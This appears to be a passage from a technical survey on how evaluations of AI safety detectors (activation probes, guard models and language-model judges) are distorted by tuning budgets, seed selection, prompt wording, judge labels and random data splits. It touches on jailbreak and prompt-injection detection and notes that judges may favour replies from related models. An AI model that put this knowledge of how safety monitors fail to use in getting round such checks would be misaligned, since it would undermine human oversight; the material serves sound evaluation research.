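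Noël reports two further mistakes, both from choosing a rule after seeing the results. Noël first required 75% agreement between halves of the test items to count the signs of the correlations as stable, and found 70%. Noël then switched to the quarter of pairs with the steepest slopes and required 90%, which reversed the verdict, but later returned to a criterion based on the slopes themselves, with its original threshold. An earlier version of the paper also recommended leaving out the first and last layers. Noël withdrew that advice after a test on new prompts, with the expected direction fixed in advance, did not show whether leaving them out made comparisons between models more or less reliable.

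## Tuning budgets, random seeds and choosing the winner

Noël inadvertently chose rules after seeing the results. Anyone who builds a detector does something similar deliberately when they try several configurations and keep the one with the best score. The more configurations a researcher tries, the higher the best score will be, even if the method is no better than its rivals.

### The expected best of n trials

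Suppose a researcher tries n configurations drawn at random from the same range, and V is the score of any one of them. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n scores is μ + cₙσ, where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table applies this formula to two invented methods. Method A averages 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and method B averages 79 with a standard deviation of 3.

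| Trials per method | cₙ | Expected best, A | Expected best, B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | A by 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.6 | 80.7 | B by 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.5 | 83.6 | B by 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5 | 86.5 | B by 4.0 |

Suppose a typical configuration of method A scores higher than one of method B, but B's scores vary more. Which method comes first can then depend on the tuning budget, because trying more configurations tends to raise B's best score more than A's.

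Unequal tuning budgets can make a method look better than an identical copy of itself. If one researcher tunes method A with ten trials and another runs the copy once, the tuned version leads by about 1.5 points on average. The same comparison with method B would give an average lead of 4.6 points. In either case, the tuned version has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, because each of the eleven trials is equally likely to be the best. A team that tries ten versions of its own probe and one version of the baseline will therefore usually report a win, even if the two methods are equally good.

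In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) use a single round of random search to estimate the expected best score for a given budget, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. They replace P(V ≤ v), the probability that a trial scores v or less, with the share of observed trials that did. Suppose five trials score 70, 74, 78, 80 and 83. For a budget of two trials, the scores get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 79.6.

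This estimate is slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, note that the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the higher score over the ten possible pairs of different trials gives 80.2, and they prove that this estimator is unbiased. The error can change a ranking. In a simulation based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original formula ranked the weaker classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25.

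Tang and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, which resamples the trials many times to compute a confidence interval for the expected best score. With 50 trials and a budget of 20, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

### Budgets in published comparisons

Dodge and colleagues applied their method to rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. They ran 50 trials of logistic regression on word counts and 50 of a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten trials, so a researcher who ran only a few would have concluded that it was better. The network did better with more trials, and after 50 its best validation accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression.

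If the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, the result is easy to interpret, because more tuning would only raise that method's expected best score. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

Giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't fully equalize their tuning. As Dodge and colleagues note, researchers already know good ranges for the settings of popular methods, so a trial may be more useful for an established method than for a new one. A trial can also take far longer for one method than for another.

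Papers often don't report their tuning budgets. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The calculation for methods A and B treats every score as exact. Suppose instead that ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, about what a test on 1,600 texts would give. The highest of the ten measured accuracies will be 81.5% on average. The extra 1.5 points are selection bias, and they disappear when someone tests the winner on new data.

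In practice, some of the spread is real and some is noise. If the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured ones have a standard deviation of 1.41. The winner of ten then has an expected measured accuracy of 82.2% and an expected true accuracy of 81.1%. In general, if both kinds of spread are normal, the share of the winner's lead that survives is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

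Small datasets make this worse. With 150 texts, the standard deviation of the error is about 3.3 points, and the best of ten equally good configurations appears 5 points better than it is. These figures assume independent errors. If all the configurations are scored on the same texts, they share part of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins, so the bias is smaller. This bias is still one reason why Natarajan and colleagues' gain from new instruction pairs was more than three times as large when they used test data to pick the pairs.

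### Nested validation and its cost

A separate test set removes the bias, but researchers with a few hundred labelled texts can't easily spare one. Nested validation lets them use every text for testing without using its label to choose the configuration that they test on it:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Choose a configuration by cross-validation on the other four parts.
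3. Train that configuration on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the five scores.

With ten equally good configurations, this average would be about 80% instead of 81.5%.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of ten configurations takes 50 training runs, while nested cross-validation takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 if the inner step also uses five folds. That many runs is usually practical for an activation probe, especially if the researcher saves the activations to disk, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for probes that read one layer. Few teams could fine-tune a guard model 255 times, so teams usually have to rely on a single validation set and a single test set for these models.

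Nested validation evaluates a tuning procedure rather than a single detector, because the five rounds may choose five different configurations. That suits a comparison of methods, but a company that needs one probe has to run the tuning again on all its data. Nested validation also corrects only for choices made inside the loop. If a researcher looks at the final scores, adds another model layer to the search and starts again, selection bias returns.

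### Opposite conclusions from two search spaces

Even an unbiased score depends on which settings the researcher searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues demonstrate this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) with three optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest, heavy ball adds momentum to it, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight.

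Cooper and colleagues first repeated an earlier study that trained an image classifier with three optimisers, SGD, heavy ball and Adam. Like that study, they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD and heavy ball had higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also searched over Adam's constant ε, all three performed about equally well. Significance tests can't resolve this contradiction, because they measure the variation between runs within a search, not the effect of changing which settings are searched.

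The gap may have closed because their later experiments used values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's recent size plus ε. When ε is that large, it outweighs the estimate, so every weight gets the same scaling and Adam becomes almost identical to heavy ball. Similarly, an attention probe that gives every token equal weight is a mean-pooling probe, so a wide enough search over attention probes includes mean pooling.

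Cooper and colleagues propose a defence based on an imaginary demon. The demon can run any searches that fit within a compute budget t, discard the results it dislikes and show the rest to a reader. They write Bp for "the reader concludes p" and ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within t". The reader is safe if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p),

which means that the demon can't make the reader believe p and also could not have made the reader believe the opposite. Strictly, the formula requires that at most one of the two is within the demon's power.

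A reader can meet this condition by accepting p only if the results support p and the demon could not have produced results that support not-p. This works because if the demon could get such a reader to accept either p or not-p, it would be both able and unable to produce results that support not-p, which is a contradiction.

Nobody can check every possible search, so the paper also offers a practical version. The researcher runs K × R random trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if all the groups support it. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the allowed searches can differ. If no setting is more than e^γ times as likely under one search as under another, the defence needs

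R ≥ √(t·e^(γK) / K).

Suppose each trial takes one unit of time, each group contains 10 trials and the demon has time for 10,000 trials. The researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials, if γ = 0.1, but about 47,000 trials if γ = 1, which is more than the demon can run. The guarantee is therefore practical only if all the allowed searches are similar. It doesn't cover the original example, because a search that fixes ε and one that varies it differ by an infinite factor.

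Cooper and colleagues handled ε separately, raising its range until Adam's performance began to fall. They then ran 200 random trials per optimiser and drew small subsets 10,000 times, recording the majority verdict each time. In 78.8% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD does not beat Adam, and in 83.2% it was that heavy ball does not beat Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept both conclusions, one who requires 80% would accept only the second, and one who requires 90% would accept neither. The required level of agreement is another choice that affects the result, and Cooper and colleagues leave it to the researcher.

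Their advice about ranges is easier to apply. A search should extend far enough that performance gets worse at its edges. If the best penalty strength for a probe is the largest one tried, the range is probably too narrow.

### The Gemini probes and their data

In their study of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues had a far larger tuning budget than most teams have. Their validation and test data came from different sources, which made it harder to choose a winner.

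The training set has 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that turn into attacks. The ordinary traffic for training comes from one Google product, and the rest of the ordinary traffic comes from another. Validation uses only prompts unrelated to coding, and testing uses only coding prompts. The test data also include known jailbreaks, attacks that another model has rewritten as stories, and prompts close to a million tokens long. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last of several code repositories.

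The long prompts are the main reason for the new probe designs. All but the linear probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, then combine the results of several heads, usually ten, each with its own trained weights.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average of all token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
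| Linear, moving average | Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Average with trained weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | Highest token score for each head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Rolling attention avoids both the dilution from averaging and the false alarms that a single high-scoring token can cause. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts can achieve the same thing. A probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

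### What choosing among 100 seeds gained

The table gives the weighted test error in per cent for three choices from each probe type's 100 seeds: the seed with the median validation error, the seed with the lowest validation error, and the seed that did best on the test data. The last is hypothetical, because a researcher can't legitimately use the test data to choose a seed.

| Probe | Median seed | Chosen on validation data | Best on test data |
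|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaEvolve, final version | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Rolling attention, with MultiMax pooling in use | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Linear, mean | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| MultiMax | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

Choosing a seed on validation data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 points across the study's ten types of probe, with a median reduction of 0.3. Choosing the best seed on the test data would have lowered it by about 2.1 points on average, so validation achieved little more than a third of the possible gain. For the linear moving-average probe, validation slightly raised the test error. Part of the remaining gap is selection bias in the last column, and part probably comes from the difference between the validation and test data, since the seed that works best on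 short prompts may not work best on long ones.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that architecture matters over 13 times as much as the choice of seed. They divide the 3.9-point gap between the best architecture and the linear mean probe by the median gain from choosing a seed, 0.3 points. With the average gain of 0.8, the ratio would be about 5. Neither ratio applies to the closest competitors. At the median seed, the first three probes in the table are only 0.4 points apart, and the MultiMax probe is third. Choosing among 100 seeds improves the MultiMax probe by 0.6 points and plain rolling attention by 0.1, which reverses their order. Like method B in the invented example, the MultiMax probe gains more from a large budget because its scores vary more.

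The linear probes may also perform worse than they could. The team repeated the comparison on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81. The logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier study, also a linear classifier, had 0.95, and the best attention probe had 0.98. The team attributes its linear probe's low score to learning rates and regularisation tuned for much larger probes. Most of the attention probe's apparent advantage on these datasets therefore comes from the linear probe's poor tuning.

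The cyberattack study has no separately tuned logistic regression, so its linear baselines may have the same problem. Better tuning probably wouldn't fix the mean probe's failure on million-token prompts, because dilution is enough to explain it. But it might reduce the gap on short attacks, where the linear mean probe missed 13.7% and rolling attention missed 8.6%.

### Automated search and alternative prompts

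The AlphaEvolve probes come from an automated search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best-scoring versions so far as examples. Starting from an attention probe, the system generated and tested about 2,500 architectures. An early winner was essentially a MultiMax probe with trained weights for its heads. The final version uses both the highest and the lowest value for each head, along with extra gates and penalties.

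Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. They think much of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they reduced this noise by running several seeds for each program. They also note that the winning programs' gains were smaller on the main test data than in the search scores.

The search had an advantage over the hand-designed probes because its score included data from long prompts, whereas the other probes were tested on long prompts only in the final test. The team later retrained the winning architectures on the standard training data, but long prompts had still influenced which architectures won. Even so, the final AlphaEvolve probe and rolling attention had almost the same error.

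The prompted classifiers had a much smaller tuning budget. Of the eight alternative prompts, some were much simpler than the original and some added instructions to prevent observed mistakes. Changing the prompt traded false alarms for missed attacks at a roughly constant rate, and no alternative reduced both. This suggests that the original was already reasonable. But nine hand-written prompts are a small search compared with 100 seeds for each probe and 2,500 generated architectures, so any advantage from the unequal budgets would have gone to the probes.

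### The final ranking and its error bars

The paper's formula for the weighted error gives each of the nine test sets its own weight, but the published totals don't follow from that formula. They match a calculation that averages the error rates within each of three groups (ordinary traffic, attacks and harmless security questions) and then weights the averages. The difference matters because the attack group has five test sets and the other groups have only two each.

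The table gives the published totals, totals recalculated from the published error rates using the formula as written, and the team's results from an earlier draft. In that draft, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the team had tuned the thresholds for that weight.

| Detector | Published | Formula as written | Earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 3.1 | 1.32 |
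| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 4.2 | 0.94 |
| Rolling attention, with MultiMax pooling in use | 2.50 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| AlphaEvolve, final version | 2.53 | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| Rolling attention | 2.64 | 4.2 | 0.88 |
| Attention | 3.53 | 7.3 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 6.7 | 1.78 |
| Linear, mean | 6.18 | 12.3 | 1.63 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63 | 8.5 | 3.90 |

Flash has the lowest error in the first two columns, but rolling attention beats both Flash and Pro with the earlier weights. The two linear probes also swap ranks in the second column. The team says it dropped the earlier weights because they led to very high rates of missed attacks. The change put the language models ahead of the team's own probes, so it doesn't look like an attempt to favour the probes. The team also claims in the text that rolling attention with MultiMax pooling outperforms all the language models, but this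 version doesn't beat both Flash and Pro in any of the three columns.

The error bars don't establish how the detectors rank, partly because they measure different things. For the probes, Kramár and colleagues estimated how much the test error would vary if they trained another 100 seeds and chose again. For Flash, which they ran once without randomness, they estimated the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The probes' bars don't include this sampling uncertainty, and the bars for Flash don't account for the choice of prompt. The team warns against reading much into the ranking of detectors whose bars overlap.

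It also compared the probes in pairs by repeatedly resampling the 100 seeds of each type and choosing the best seed on validation data each time. The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%, no better than chance.

The first of these results is probably less certain than it looks. A resample of 100 seeds drawn with replacement from the same 100 contains the original winner 63% of the time, so most resamples choose the same seed again. The team smoothed the data to reduce this problem when calculating the error bars, but doesn't mention smoothing for the paired comparisons. A better test would probably still find a large gap between rolling attention and the linear probes, but the exact percentages might change.

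### Whether the best of 100 seeds is a fair result

A company that wants to deploy a probe can justifiably train 100 and keep the one that does best on validation data. It will run that particular probe, and a separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Probes also have the advantage of needing little compute to train, so a comparison with equal compute could reasonably allow 100 probe runs for each guard model run.

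The same score is weaker evidence about which architecture is better, because it depends not only on the quality of a typical run but also on how much runs vary and how well the validation data identifies good ones. Someone who rebuilds rolling attention with MultiMax pooling and trains it once should expect an error of about 3.1%, not 2.5%. With a different validation set, even another 100 seeds might not reproduce the 2.5% figure.

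Kramár and colleagues selected the plain rolling attention probe for further work because its results varied much less between seeds than those of the version with MultiMax pooling, which had slightly lower test error.

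## Prompt wording and harm labels in language-model classifiers

Guard models and prompted classifiers usually come already trained, so researchers who test them have no training seed to choose. They must still choose a prompt, and its wording can change which classifier ranks first. Researchers also often use a language model to label which test texts are harmful, and the wording of that prompt can change the labels.

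### How a template produces a score

A language-model classifier receives each text inside a template, which states the policy and specifies the form of the answer. The researcher then reads either the answer itself or its probability. For the probability, they take the raw scores that the model gives to the two possible answers at the start of its reply. If these are u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", then

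p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

With u = 2 and s = 1, p is 0.73. If different prompt wording lowers u to 0.5, p drops to 0.38, and the classifier no longer flags the text at a threshold of 0.5.

Templates can contain other settings. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard model whose template accepts a custom policy and has a switch that makes the model reason before its verdict. On a test with a policy for a film production, the model has an F1 of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.73 with it. A competing model, Granite Guardian 3.3, has 0.81, so which model scores higher depends on whether reasoning is on. With a policy for a game, reasoning raises Nemotron's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83.

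Detectors in the same comparison don't always apply the same policy. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test on conversations with AI companions, gave the general language models the benchmark's policy in a shared prompt, while Qwen3Guard kept its own fixed policy. Some of Qwen3Guard's answers marked wrong on this test could be correct under its own policy.

A template is therefore a hyperparameter, and researchers can tune it on validation data like any other.

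### Twelve prompts for one judge

A prompted classifier that evaluates other models' replies is often called a judge. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half ask for a claim-by-claim assessment of a reply, and half ask for one overall assessment. Half of each kind also describe the judge as an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations has three wordings, and all 12 prompts define harm the same way.

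The judge applied every prompt to the replies of six models to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of replies labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rewording a prompt within one of the four combinations changed this share by 20.1 percentage points.

To measure how much the rankings changed, Zhang used Kendall's correlation. It compares two rankings pair by pair:

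τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for four of the models under two of the prompts.

| Model | Claim by claim, no persona | Overall assessment, expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
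| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 15.0 |

Four models make six pairs. Sonnet looks safer than Kimi and GLM under the first prompt and less safe than both under the second. The other four pairs keep their order, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. The other two models, DeepSeek and MiniMax M2, have the highest and lowest rates under both prompts. Including them adds nine pairs, all of which keep their order, and raises τ to (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73.

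Across all pairs of prompts, the mean τ for the six models is 0.89, so on average the rankings from two prompts differ on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. Agreement is this high largely because some models' rates are far apart. DeepSeek is the least safe under every prompt, even though its rate nearly triples between prompts. A set of six models with similar rates would probably have a much lower τ.

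The reversals occur mostly among the models in the middle of the ranking. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two prompts put a pair of models in different orders. The order of GLM and Sonnet differed between prompts in 83.6% of the resamples, and the order of Kimi and Sonnet differed in 67.9%. These figures are high partly because a reversal requires only one of the 12 prompts to differ from the rest. On the full set of requests, Sonnet ranks as safer than GLM under nine prompts, GLM ranks as safer under two, and they tie under one.

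In both of these pairs, Sonnet was judging its own replies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that judges may favour replies from related models. Zhang's data can't show whether that happened here, or which prompt is most accurate, because nobody labelled the replies by hand.

Most of the disagreement between prompts concerns copyright, which accounts for a quarter of the requests. The share of replies judged harmful there varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in every other category. Zhang suggests that harm is debatable in cases such as a paraphrase of a protected text. For chemical and biological weapons, the share varied by 4.3 points, so the wording of the judge's prompt may matter much less in studies of those risks.

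### Seven templates for five guard models

Developers supply a prompt template with their guard models, but researchers who compare several models sometimes use the same template for all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guard models on 1,445 prompts, using seven templates with each model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

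| Guard model | Own template | Generic template | Best of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian come first and second with every template. ShieldGemma comes third with four templates and last with two. Giving every model the same generic template disadvantages ShieldGemma, which scores 14.6 points lower than with its own template, while the others lose at most 2.2.

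A template can change accuracy simply by making a model flag more or fewer texts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 935 are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would be right 64.7% of the time, more often than three of the five models were with their own templates. Some templates also led to answers in which Young's software could not recognise a verdict, as happened with 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs.

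Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested smaller prompt changes on four general language models. In the original prompt, answering A flags a text and answering B leaves it unflagged. Hu swapped the letters in one version and reworded the instruction in another. The accuracies below, in per cent, are calculated from Hu's error rates on 200 XSTest prompts, half of them harmful.

| Model | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instruction reworded |
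|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.5 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.0 | 93.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 |

A different model ranks first with each classifier prompt. The leads are only four to six prompts out of 200, so chance could account for them, but the swap improved Gemma's result by 20 prompts. Gemma seems biased toward the letter A, and OLMo toward B. On texts about everyday ethics, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% when B was changed to mean "flag". Rerunning the original classifier prompt with new seeds would not have revealed this, because the error rates hardly differed between seeds.

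Other evidence suggests that labels are more stable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two newer models and reports that 95% of Gemma 4's decisions and 96% of Qwen3.5's stayed the same as the policy in the prompt became more detailed. But the test used random posts, most of which are presumably harmless under any version of the policy. Even a change in 4% or 5% of decisions could reverse a lead of one or two points.

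### Repeated runs and averaged prompts

A classifier that samples its answers at random can also give different verdicts for the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates this noise from the effect of wording by running 25 judges on reworded prompts and on exact repeats. For almost every judge and task, verdicts agreed less across rewordings than across repeats.

Sampling noise is a particular concern for guard models that reason before they answer, because a different chain of reasoning can lead to a different verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained several such models and ran each four times on the same tests. On the standard safety benchmarks, the standard deviation of the combined F1 was only 0.002 to 0.004. Their main reasoning model scored 0.841 and a version trained without reasoning scored 0.832, a gap that sampling noise is unlikely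 to explain. Three of their improved versions were effectively tied at 0.846, 0.847 and 0.848.

The noise was larger on CoSA, a benchmark with unusual policies, where the standard deviation reached 0.022. A model trained on the full dataset scored 0.882 on CoSA and one trained on 5,000 examples scored 0.862, but four runs are too few to establish that difference. The choice of training examples can affect scores more than the sampling of answers does. With random sets of 500 examples, F1 on the safety benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.016.

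In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models whether an input was safe, using 15 differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The estimated probability of harm for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Only some prompts allowed an explanation after the verdict, but 87% of the variance came from differences in wording among prompts with the same output format.

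Averaging the probabilities from several prompts reduces this problem. Suppose three prompts give a harmful image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. Their log losses, −log(p), are 0.11, 0.51 and 3.00, with a mean of 1.20. The average probability is 0.52, which has a log loss of 0.66. The log loss of the average can never exceed the average log loss, because −log(p) is convex, rising more steeply as p approaches 0.

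That guarantee doesn't cover the best single prompt, which has a lower loss than the average in this example. In the experiment, however, averaging all 15 prompts gave a lower loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement over a median prompt, but required running the model three times per input.

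Running a single prompt chosen with labelled data takes less computation than averaging over 15 prompts. Weng and colleagues used one benchmark to choose a prompt and a correction for its overconfidence, and they fitted a similar correction to the 15-prompt average. The single prompt had a lower loss than the average on new data from the same benchmark (0.546 vs. 0.566) but a higher loss on the other benchmark (0.680 vs. 0.651).

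A lower log loss doesn't necessarily mean better detection. For two models, the uncorrected prompt with the lowest loss on the training data had an AUROC below 0.5. Its loss was lowest because it was less confident when it was wrong. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on the training data, the average detected 29.7% of harmful inputs in the first benchmark's test set, while a single prompt chosen for that threshold detected 30.7%.

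### When a language model supplies the labels

If a language-model judge decides which texts are harmful, its sensitivity to prompt wording affects the results for every detector in the comparison. In Zhang's experiment, the two prompts whose results differed most on DeepSeek's replies must have produced different labels for roughly a quarter of them. Choosing one prompt over the other would therefore substantially change the labels used to test probes on those replies.

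The same text can legitimately get different labels under different policies. *CoPE* (2025) describes training a classifier on identical texts with contradictory labels, each correct under a slightly different policy. For instance, one hate-speech policy might protect a group that another leaves out. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, public benchmarks also differ in their policies, more so for prompts than for replies. But if the policy stays the same and a label changes because the classifier's prompt says "seasoned specialist" instead of "senior evaluator", the label is wrong under at least one of the two wordings.

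Random labelling errors usually don't change how detectors rank. Suppose detector A is right on 92% of texts and detector B on 90.5%, and the judge mislabels a random 4%. The detectors' expected accuracies fall to 88.6% and 87.3%, so A still leads.

The result can be different if B tends to label texts the way the judge does, perhaps because it runs on the same language model or was trained on the judge's labels. In this invented example, people have labelled 1,000 texts, and the judge's labels differ from theirs on 40.

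| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the human labels | 920 | 905 |
| Agrees with the people on the 40 disputed texts | 30 | 10 |
| Agrees with the judge on the 40 disputed texts | 10 | 30 |
| Correct by the judge's labels | 900 | 925 |

A loses 30 correct answers and gains 10 under the judge's labels, while B loses 10 and gains 30. A's 1.5-point lead becomes a 2.5-point lead for B, although neither detector's verdicts have changed. Relabelling just eight texts could have reversed the order, if A had matched the human labels and B the judge's on all eight.

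Some evidence suggests that judges share labeling tendencies. Hu had two judges from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel samples from six benchmarks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 25 texts from Aegis, a content-safety dataset, kappa was 0.91 between the two judges but only 0.68 and 0.61 between each judge and the dataset's labels. This sample is small, and the gap may reflect errors in the Aegis labels. On the other five benchmarks, the judges agreed with the existing labels about as well as with each other. Hu didn't test whether a detector related to either judge would have benefited from that judge's labels.

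Judges can also be wrong far more often than in the invented example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreak attempts and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance. The human labels covered only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result is a reason for caution about labels for attack data, but it doesn't estimate how accurate judges are on ordinary traffic.

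People can check which detector is more accurate by relabelling only the texts on which A and B disagree. If A and B give the same verdict on a text, correcting the judge's label changes both accuracies by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. In the example, A makes 80 errors by the human labels and B makes 95, so they can disagree on at most 175 of the 1,000 texts.

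## Test data from new sources and classifiers that see only words

A test can be unfair even with correct labels if its texts resemble the training texts in ways unrelated to harm. Researchers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle them and set aside a random share for testing. Each dataset has its own topics, text lengths and layout, so the test texts share these features with the training texts.

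Many of these datasets contain only harmful or only harmless texts, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a pool has 1,000 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless emails, and 95% of the emails but only 2% of the jailbreaks open with a greeting. On a random split, a rule that flags every text without a greeting would have a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same rule would flag nearly all harmless chatbot questions, which rarely open with a greeting.

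On a random split, a detector that follows this rule can score as well as one that recognises harm. The random split raises the score of any detector trained on the pool, though not always by the same amount, because some detectors pick up shortcuts more easily than others. Kramár and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking their ordinary training traffic and ordinary test traffic from different Google products.

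### Holding out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing turns every test into a held-out-source test. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the researcher trains K detectors, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each detector on the dataset missing from its training data:

scoreᵢ = metric(detector trained on every Dⱼ with j ≠ i, tested on Dᵢ).

The researcher also has to choose the hyperparameters without using the held-out dataset. A strict way to do this, similar to nested validation, is to run a second leave-one-out loop inside the first, so 17 datasets require 17 × 16 = 272 training runs for each configuration.

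A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, because it has no positive-negative pairs to rank. Researchers can report accuracy at a fixed threshold instead, or pool the scores from all K tests and calculate one AUROC. Pooling mixes scores from K different detectors, so if one detector scores everything higher than another does, the pooled AUROC drops even if each ranks its own test data perfectly.

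### How far scores fall on attack prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in data the model will read, such as an email. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the user's message. The table gives its AUROC.

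| Model | Five-fold cross-validation | Held-out datasets, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe ranks 0.4% of harmful-harmless pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on held-out datasets. The held-out scores may still be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer and token position for the other three models by held-out accuracy.

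Datasets with a single class can't account for the whole gap. The jayavibhav dataset, named after its creator, is half harmful and half harmless, and Llama's accuracy on it falls from 94.5% to 69.1% when none of its examples are in the training data. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, accuracy falls only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

The activations contain enough information for a probe to use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut. A logistic regression trained to identify that dataset was right 89.1% of the time. But when Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the probe, held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points instead of rising. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the directions that identify a dataset therefore also seem to help detect harm.

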